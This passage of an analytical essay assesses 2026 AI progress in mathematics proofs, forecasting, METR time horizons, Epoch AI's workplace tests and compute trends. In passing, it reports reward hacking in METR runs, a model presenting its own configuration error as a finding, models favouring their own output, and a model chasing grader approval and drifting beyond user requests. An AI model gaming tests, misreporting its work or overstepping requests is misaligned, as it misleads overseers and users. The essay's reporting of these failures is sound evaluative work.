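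On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, in a release mathematicians now call "The Drop". Williams counts 706 significant results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives a total of 377 and reports that most of them took a single prompt each. The single prompts are more relevant to Smith's phrase "all on its own" than the total is.

Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the result also settles in every dimension the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn around. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

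### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. They apply Newton's laws to every point in the fluid, with terms for pressure and for viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow more slowly than water. One of the Millennium problems is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. If not, the flow can develop a singularity, or blow-up, in which the calculated speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real water can't do that, so the equations would stop describing the fluid where a blow-up occurred.

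The question had been open for roughly 90 years when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that blow-ups can happen. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, quotes the company's account of the work. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumors that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. It set an unreleased model to work on all the still-open Millennium problems and a few other important questions. The agents had their proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000.

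OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean and verifying it. Lean is a programming language for stating mathematical arguments so exactly that a computer can check every step. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is a far stricter test than asking another LLM whether an argument looks convincing.

By this account, people built the model, chose the problems and started the run, and the agents did the mathematics. How independently the agents worked is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the problem. They had made heavy use of Anthropic's model Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after news of their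 work had reached the company. He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training.

Nobody outside OpenAI can determine whether the drafts were in the training data. If they were, the agents had much more help than one would assume from 88 hours of solitary work. Even if they weren't, the rumor was useful, because OpenAI could infer from it that spending heavily on these problems might be worthwhile.

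On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge, two mathematicians working with AI, announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, which AI had reached sooner with almost no human direction. This is one of the few direct comparisons between AI alone and a team of people and AI at the frontier of a subject, and the people still added something. The comparison is imperfect because the two sides used different models and Buckmaster and Alpöge had much more time.

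### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, in the course of studying how the prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers. It concerns the zeta function:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Here $s$ is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum approaches a finite value only when the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other value of $s$ except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

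The zeros matter because they determine how far the number of primes up to $x$ can differ from a smooth estimate. If Riemann was right, the error is never much larger than the square root of $x$. Thousands of published results had depended on the assumption that he was.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the four-page note in which Alpöge sketches the argument. The argument starts from Sergei Stepanov's method for proving a similar statement in finite number systems. The method bounds the number of solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that has a zero, repeated many times, at each solution. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for $m$ of them, there are at most $d/m$ solutions.

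But "many times over" has no obvious meaning for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one type of highly symmetric function into another type of function. The chain gets longer as the argument includes more primes.

Alpöge contributed more to this proof than anyone at OpenAI did to the Navier–Stokes run. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and Quanta Magazine judges that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. The proof therefore doesn't show that AI could have done it alone. But Alpöge also writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he has not yet mastered large parts of the proof.

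There was no paper to referee. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and not a single explanatory comment. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of any such proof, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports how volunteers answered them within a day:

| Question | How the volunteers answered it |
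|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? | The proof uses the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already examined |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does it prove that statement, and not an altered version? | Two independent tools compared the statements and found them identical |
| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it |

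Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers also ran the checks on an inert copy, so that no malicious code hidden in the original could interfere. Maier adds that a search of the files found no new axioms and no use of "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a step they haven't proved.

The proof is correct, but hardly anyone understands it. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's sketch "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Alpöge first said the prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted he had padded it as a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

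Hours after the announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres recounts that within hours, readers using AI models were reporting problems in it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak about the AI proof.

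### Physics and forecasting

AI has done nearly as well in some other subjects, though mathematics might be a special case. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. The calculations were unpublished, so the model could not have found the answers in its training data. It got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

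Forecasting is a different sort of test, because nobody knows the answers when the contest starts. People have not been good at forecasting AI. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

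Metaculus is a website where participants assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. It was the first time an AI had won (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson calls a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

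These results are an early test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, though it does at chess. Smith gives a reason besides chance why forecasting accuracy might have a limit. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error about the future, however clever the forecaster is.

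The prediction has held so far. It implies a tie, and the bots have been near parity for two seasons, after closing a gap of 20 points in a year. Those scores are roughly what we would expect if the bots had reached a ceiling, but also if they were on their way to overtaking the humans. The Cup counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor, though they were most confident about teams of trained people, and any single tournament rewards luck as well as skill. Metaculus questions are also not all about geopolitics. A clear lead for the bots over professional teams on elections and wars, repeated for several seasons, would refute their prediction.

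But a ceiling would offer people only limited reassurance, because it would keep them from retaking the lead as well as keeping AI from getting far ahead. A forecasting team that only matches a bot is also at a disadvantage on cost, since its members are expensive and can't work around the clock, while a company can run as many copies of the bot as it can pay for.

### Questions without an answer key

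Each of these tests has a way to determine which answers are right. Olympiad graders follow a marking scheme, software checks Lean proofs, and forecasts can be compared with what happens. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes on Noahpinion, thinks this is a large part of why AI excels at mathematics and coding. He argues that most of what matters comes from less well-behaved complex systems, where even a better reasoner lacks facts that can be learned only through contact with the world.

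In the Riemann project, Claude and Alpöge produced a proof that a computer could check, but their explanation of the theorem, which only readers could judge, ran to 60,000 pages that Alpöge himself considered unfit to publish. This may reflect a lack of effort as much as a lack of ability. Alpöge admits that he was careless about length, expects that most of the material is unnecessary and plans a proper account. Tao's use of AI to understand the Jacobian counterexample suggests that models can also be good at explaining when someone asks them the right questions.

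Contests with set questions also don't test the ability to choose a question. Riemann posed his problem in 1859, the Clay Mathematics Institute put it on a list in 2000, and OpenAI had its agents work through that list. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or an unsuspected connection between two fields. Choosing them therefore means judging what will be fruitful, and nobody has tested how well AI does this. In his March post, Smith quoted a description of research with Google's models in which people still chose the problems, checked every proof and decided what was new. Lean has since taken over much of the checking. Smith still expects that AI will need people to tell it which mathematics they want and why.

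A list of triumphs is also a poor guide to how often AI succeeds. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to one. With a reliable checker, a low success rate hardly matters. Suppose that 10,000 agents work independently and each has one chance in a thousand of finding a proof. The chance that they all fail is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Lean discards the wrong answers, and the company publishes the right one. But a person who asks one of those agents a single question, and has no way to check the reply, gets a wrong answer 999 times in 1,000. (The numbers are invented, and real agents share their work, but the effect is the same for any large search.)

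*TheoPhysEval* is better evidence of reliability because it used a fixed set of questions and counted the failure along with the successes. But with only 50 questions, a score of 49 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100%, and that rate applies only to problems that a physicist has already made precise. Williams raises the possibility that AI can solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, which involves working out what the couple want, dealing with a caterer who cancels, and noticing missed bookings in time.

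## How much work AI can do alone

Most paid work lacks the exact questions and checkable answers of mathematics, so AI's success in mathematics doesn't show how much paid work it could take over. Smith's evidence about work all comes from software: the METR curve, a remark by a Spotify executive, and an app that two journalists made with AI. The curve is by far the strongest of these, but it measures something narrower than how long an AI can work.

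### How METR draws the curve

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR calls it a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

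METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, generally with the same instructions and tools people had. The agent tries each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Software can grade the results because every task has a clear criterion for success. Reviewers also look for runs where the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the test, a practice researchers call reward hacking.

The last step turns these passes and failures into one number. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success against the logarithm of the task's length. With logarithms, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to sixteen. The curve has this form:

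$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

- $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- $p(t)$ is the chance that the AI completes it.
- $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time.
- $b$ is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls each time the task gets twice as long.

Suppose a hypothetical model has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 1-hour task is three doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.8 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.165), or about 86%. A 32-hour task is two doublings longer, so the exponent is 1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 3.32), or about 23%.

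| Time a person needs | Invented model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 puts the 80% horizon 2.3 doublings below 8 hours, at about 1.6 hours. At 99%, the invented model's horizon falls to tasks that take a person about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons for real models. Doing so would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

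An "8-hour" model may therefore fail one in seven tasks that take a person an hour. The 50% success rate at the horizon is also an average, and a model's odds can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks it could do reliably could get much better than even odds.

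The horizon uses the time a task takes people as a stand-in for its difficulty, and doesn't measure how long an AI works. Smith introduces the curve by saying that AI used to be unable "to work on a task for a long period of time", though he then defines it correctly. Scientific American makes a bigger mistake by describing it as how long a model can reliably sustain a complex task before it fails. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, so a model could have a horizon of eight hours without ever working for eight hours. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

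### Twelve hours and rising

METR rebuilt its test shortly before Smith's essay came out. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models in the first version. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

Time horizons rose as steeply as Smith said. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a horizon of 2 seconds for the 2019 model GPT-2, about 2 hours for OpenAI's o3, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In November 2025, the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours and 42 minutes.

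METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February, a week after the essay. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 in March after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting.

To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs tasks on which the model often fails. Few of its tasks are hard enough for a very good model, so estimates at this level are fragile. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also lists several later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without a time horizon. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is old by the standards of late 2026, and the best current models are probably too capable for the test to measure reliably.

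Reward hacking is another reason for doubt. According to Metavert, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

METR can estimate how fast the horizon is growing with more confidence than it can estimate the latest value. Its current fit shows the horizon doubling every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. That is about sevenfold growth per year, and the interval corresponds to a range of fivefold to elevenfold. The older estimate, a doubling every seven months, implied growth of a little over threefold per year.

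A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings above 12 hours. If the trend since 2023 continued from February 2026, the 50% horizon would get there around the middle of 2027. At the older pace it would take until the spring of 2028. (The published range for month-long tasks is 2027 to 2031.)

Smith writes that there is "no sign of a slowdown in progress", and on this measure he was right. METR finds that an exponential fits its data far better than a straight line. It rejects an S-shaped trend because it has seen no slowing, but notes that the early part of an S looks like an exponential. So the data can't show where growth would level off, if it does.

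### A contractor with no background

METR interprets its curve more cautiously than many of the people who share it. It says on its page that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

One reason is that the people METR times have never seen the task before, like a new hire or a freelancer on the first day. An employee who already knows the code, the customers and what went wrong last year could finish many of the same tasks sooner. METR says its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would take, which makes AI's horizon look longer than it would if measured against experienced employees.

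The tasks are also nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model could, for example, have a horizon of days for some work and minutes for other work.

The most serious problem is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real jobs. Each task is self-contained and its instructions define success, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance "drops substantially" when someone judges the work as a whole.

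In the SWE-bench benchmark, AI repairs faults in real software projects and passes if the repaired program passes automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that maintainers of such projects rejected half of the AI's passing solutions because of the quality of the code and breaches of the project's conventions. Automatic tests can show that a fault is gone, but usually not whether the next programmer will be able to understand the repair.

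### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

The research group Epoch AI has tested AI on the kind of work that METR leaves out. The testing began in February 2026, the month of Smith's essay, when senior researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do his own job. AI failed every task, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes choosing tasks that people do at work and checking regularly how well AI does them, because benchmarks kept running into the same bottlenecks.

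By October, Epoch had turned the idea into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as employees do. Staff then graded each result against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would also have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch would be content to let AI do the task.

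Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. They write that if a person had submitted the work, every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for six newer models tested in November. Again, none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. On one task, analyzing a data center, two Claude models reached the level that Epoch expects of a contractor.

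A model can average 82% and still pass no tasks, because passing means meeting every requirement. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per requirement, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% it does so about 14% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Real requirements aren't independent, and some are much harder than others, but the arithmetic shows why partial scores can climb for a long time before a model passes anything, and why passes may then come quickly.

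The failures were often errors of judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A careful assistant might also set the limit too low, but would probably question why so many answers were missing.

Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart so crowded that it communicated little, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. In research tasks, Hong and colleagues found that models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important results. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which could make it harder for them to catch their own errors. The researchers found AI better at clearly defined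 work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work.

The headline result, "none on any task," is true of the tasks Epoch kept in its test but would be misleading as a description of everything its employees do. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch is also a single small organization whose staff study AI for a living, so their work isn't typical of office jobs.

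A larger test, the Remote Labor Index, points the same way. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's, and count the project as automated if the AI's is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark was first released. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, about twice the score of Opus 4.8, though it still fell short on most projects.

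Users have also noticed a difference between benchmark scores and performance on real work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wanted. He finds it very good at producing answers an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one writer's reading of mostly negative user feedback, but it would help explain why Astra tied with Fable 5.2 on benchmarks but finished 17 points behind it on Epoch's tasks.

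### Spotify's best developers

The Spotify story comes from a call with investors about the company's fourth-quarter results. Gustav Söderström, the co-chief executive, said his most senior engineers had told him that they "haven't written a single line of code since December", according to Business Chief's *Why Spotify's Co-CEO Says Top Engineers No Longer Code*. He added, "They actually only generate code and supervise it."

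Smith repeats the claim fairly but leaves out that the engineers supervise the AI. Technology Magazine's *Why Spotify Senior Engineers are Handing the Keyboard to AI* describes them as guiding the AI and reviewing what it produces. Söderström did not say that AI was doing their jobs. TechSpot reports that they use an internal system called Honk, built around Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which lets them deploy new code remotely.

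The remark is limited evidence because it is secondhand, covers about two months and gives no number of engineers. Chief executives also have reason to sound advanced in front of investors, and TechSpot noted that Söderström was praising AI as all chief executives do. heise online's *Spotify Co-CEO* reports that online readers had mixed reactions.

Still, there is no good reason to doubt the basic fact. An experienced programmer can describe a change in English and read the result faster than most people could type it. But the story can't show how the same tools would perform without such people. The best developers at a large software company know what to ask for and can recognize a bad answer. Scientific American likewise says coding agents can do dramatically more "in the hands of skilled coders".

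### The copy of Monday.com

The other anecdote involves people with no such skill. VibecodedThis reports in *A CNBC Host Just Built a Monday.com Clone With AI* that Deirdre Bosa of CNBC used Claude to make a working copy of Monday.com in under an hour, for between $5 and $15. This is pure vibe coding, since the person giving the instructions could not have written or checked the code.

The demonstration shows that a beginner can now make a usable program by talking to an AI, which is impressive even to non-experts. But an hour is too short to show whether the copy would keep a company's data safe, cope with thousands of users or still work after a year of changes. Monday.com's customers pay for those things as well as for the screens Bosa copied.

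The company's share price did fall soon afterward, as Smith wrote, but the drop came after the company gave investors a disappointing forecast for 2026. Raghunath (2026), in *Monday.com Stock Falls on Weak Sales Outlook Amid AI Disruption Fears*, reports that the shares lost more than 21% on Monday 9 February and ended the day at $78. That implies a price of about $99 before the announcement, already some 70% below their high of $335 over the previous year.

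The copy can't explain most of the decline, which came before it, and the forecast is a far more likely trigger for the crash itself. Fear of AI probably made things worse, though. Raghunath names both slowing growth and the threat of AI as the company's problems, and CTech's *SaaS rout deepens as AI fears hammer Wix and monday.com* links an earlier fall to the release of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work. Bosa's program appeared in a week when software shares lost roughly $285 billion, and investors who were already selling the whole industry hardly needed the program as a reason to sell.

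Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which can differ from what customers have done. Monday.com's revenue was still 24% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Webull saw no sign of disruption in Monday.com's numbers. This is somewhat reassuring for the company but doesn't prove it is safe, since businesses on annual contracts would take time to leave.

94040's *Monday's Retreat* gives the most balanced view of the threat. It says many mainstream companies are unlikely to stop buying software and build their own. But Monday.com originally appealed to customers because they could improvise their own tools without writing code, and vibe coding also lets them do that. Copying Monday.com is now such a common first exercise that the newsletter calls it the "hello world" of vibe coding, after the one-line program that beginners traditionally write.

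### Who still reads the code

Even if AI's code becomes better than people's, as Smith expects, human review could still be worth paying for. Programmers make mistakes, so many software teams have one person review another's code before using it. This is worthwhile as long as the review costs less than the damage it prevents. Suppose that reviewing a change costs $100 and catches any fault, and that an undetected fault costs $1,000. If half of all changes are faulty, skipping review costs an average of $500 per change, so review saves money. If only one in a hundred is faulty, skipping review costs an average of $10 per change, so review loses money. But in a payment system, where a fault might cost $1 million, the same one-in-a-hundred rate means an average loss of $10,000 per change, far more than the $100 review.

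By this reasoning, Smith's prediction should come true for some software long before the rest. It already has for Bosa's copy, since no engineer needs to inspect a program made for a television segment. Banks and hospitals should be among the last to stop checking code. AI could also do part of the review, although Epoch's finding that models favor their own work suggests that a model shouldn't be the only reviewer of what it wrote.

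By late 2026, AI was clearly writing a great deal of code, but it was much less clear how closely people read it. Alphabet said in 2026 that AI generated half of the new code at Google. That figure counts code the same whether an engineer read every line or nobody opened it.

The limited evidence suggests that people were still checking AI's work. Hong and colleagues wrote in October that AI's output could be helpful but still needed a person to find and fix the mistakes. Even the chart-making that Epoch partly handed over to AI works only "most of the time", so someone has to check the charts. A month later Mowshowitz warned that GPT-6.2 Astra commonly drifted beyond what the user had asked for. Automatic tests tend to miss this kind of fault because the code may work perfectly and still do something nobody requested.

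### Why the evidence points different ways

These results are compatible because each one gives AI a different share of the job:

| Evidence | What AI does | Who decides whether it is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| METR curve | A self-contained software task with clear instructions | A program, with some human review |
| Epoch AI's study | A complete piece of an employee's work | Epoch's staff, using a rubric |
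| Remote Labor Index | A freelance project | Evaluators who compare it with a professional's version |
| Spotify | Code that a senior engineer asked for | That engineer |
| Copy of Monday.com | A program that resembles an existing one | The people who asked for it |

Suppose a music company wants a better way to recommend songs. A senior engineer talks to colleagues, decides what is worth trying and divides it into five well-defined pieces. AI writes all five, each of which would take a contractor a day. Three pass their tests and two fail. The engineer rejects one of the three because it would be hard to maintain, explains what is wrong with the two that failed, and accepts new versions that afternoon.

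The AI in this example has a long time horizon because it completed more than half of a set of day-long tasks on the first attempt. The engineer can truthfully tell the boss that she hasn't written a line of code. But if the company had given AI the whole job without supervision, the result would have failed Epoch's test, because nobody would have chosen the right pieces or noticed the bad one.

Smith is therefore right that AI was "taking over much of software engineering", if that means writing the code. His larger argument also depends on AI making decisions, because he expects it to act with "less and less human decision-making in the loop". Söderström's engineers stopped typing code but still made the decisions. AI still does worst on the tests that leave decisions to it, although it is improving at them quickly. Fable 5.2's score of 82% is 17 points higher than Fable 5.1's a month earlier,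 if Epoch graded both rounds the same way.

None of this evidence compares AI with a team. METR times individual contractors, the freelance projects are judged against a single professional's work, and Epoch asks what it would expect of an employee. An AI could pass all of these tests and still be worse than a good department at building a product over two years, where the work includes settling disagreements and abandoning plans that aren't working. It might also be better, since copies of an agent can work in parallel at any hour. METR's tasks are a reliable guide only up to 16 hours of work, and a two-year project takes each person about 4,000 hours.

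## Computing power and AI that improves AI

Smith expects AI to catch up wherever people still do better, because the world is paying for far more computing power and AI is increasingly building its own successors. Progress continued in the ten months after his essay, but better methods seem to have contributed more to it than bigger training runs, which readers couldn't tell from his chart of planned spending.

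### The money behind the chart

By November, the AI spending Smith had pointed to was large enough to show up in national statistics. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The first figure understates the spending because most of the money goes to imports, and GDP counts only domestic production. Furman expects the boom to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history.

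Revenue pays for part of this. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Some of that apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate rises even if neither company speeds up.

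The trend has since weakened at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. Smith predicted that next year's compute would be "far greater" again. It probably will be, but only while investors keep funding it in expectation of future revenue.

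### What more compute buys

When Smith writes that AI's abilities "scale with" compute, he is relying on a pattern that researchers call a scaling law. As they train models with more compute, the models' errors fall in a regular way:

$$E(C) = a\,C^{-b}$$

- $C$ is the compute used for training.
- $E(C)$ is the model's error, for example at predicting the next word of a text.
- $a$ sets the level of error at the start.
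- $b$ sets how quickly the error falls as compute grows.

If $b$ were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 21%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times the compute. A company that wants to keep improving at a steady rate therefore has to keep multiplying its budget. Under a scaling law alone, spending far more than ever before may bring only another improvement of the usual size, rather than an acceleration.

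Prediction error also doesn't quite measure what Smith means by ability. Researchers long thought that a training budget could not reliably predict benchmark results. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law describes the logarithm of a model's accuracy on several popular benchmarks, provided that the amount of training text stays in proportion to the size of the model. With the same invented exponent of 0.1, a model that answers 50% of questions correctly would reach about 58% with ten times the compute, 65% with a hundred times and 71% with a thousand times. So Smith describes the pattern correctly, although accuracy rises much more slowly than the training budget.

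### Better methods

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means getting more out of the same compute through better training methods, data or designs. Kaplan's statement was notable because his 2020 work helped make scaling laws famous. The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including some that advanced the frontier of AI's abilities. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude.

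Kaplan's article describes one source of the recent gains. A company first trains a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Researchers measure how well the model predicts by its loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming or science problems and learns from what succeeds. The pretraining loss doesn't measure what the model learns in this second stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from the article for four OpenAI models. The last column gives each model's score on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

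| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but it scored 12 points lower than o3. Public data show a similar pattern. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its own index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

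Ho and colleagues' earlier paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency was increasing about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 36 units of compute today would take one unit in two years.

This makes Smith's chart weaker evidence than he thought, but it doesn't weaken his forecast. He had also predicted that AI would search for better algorithms, and progress that depends on ideas can continue even if construction slows. IT之家 reports that McCandlish made a similar point, saying that AI's abilities may improve faster as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even without much larger training runs.

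Compute still matters a great deal. The 10<sup>26</sup> figure is for training one model, and companies also need computers to test hundreds of ideas that fail and to run the finished models for customers. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic already has a better model than those it sells. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November, and the November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2.

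### Memory and learning on the job

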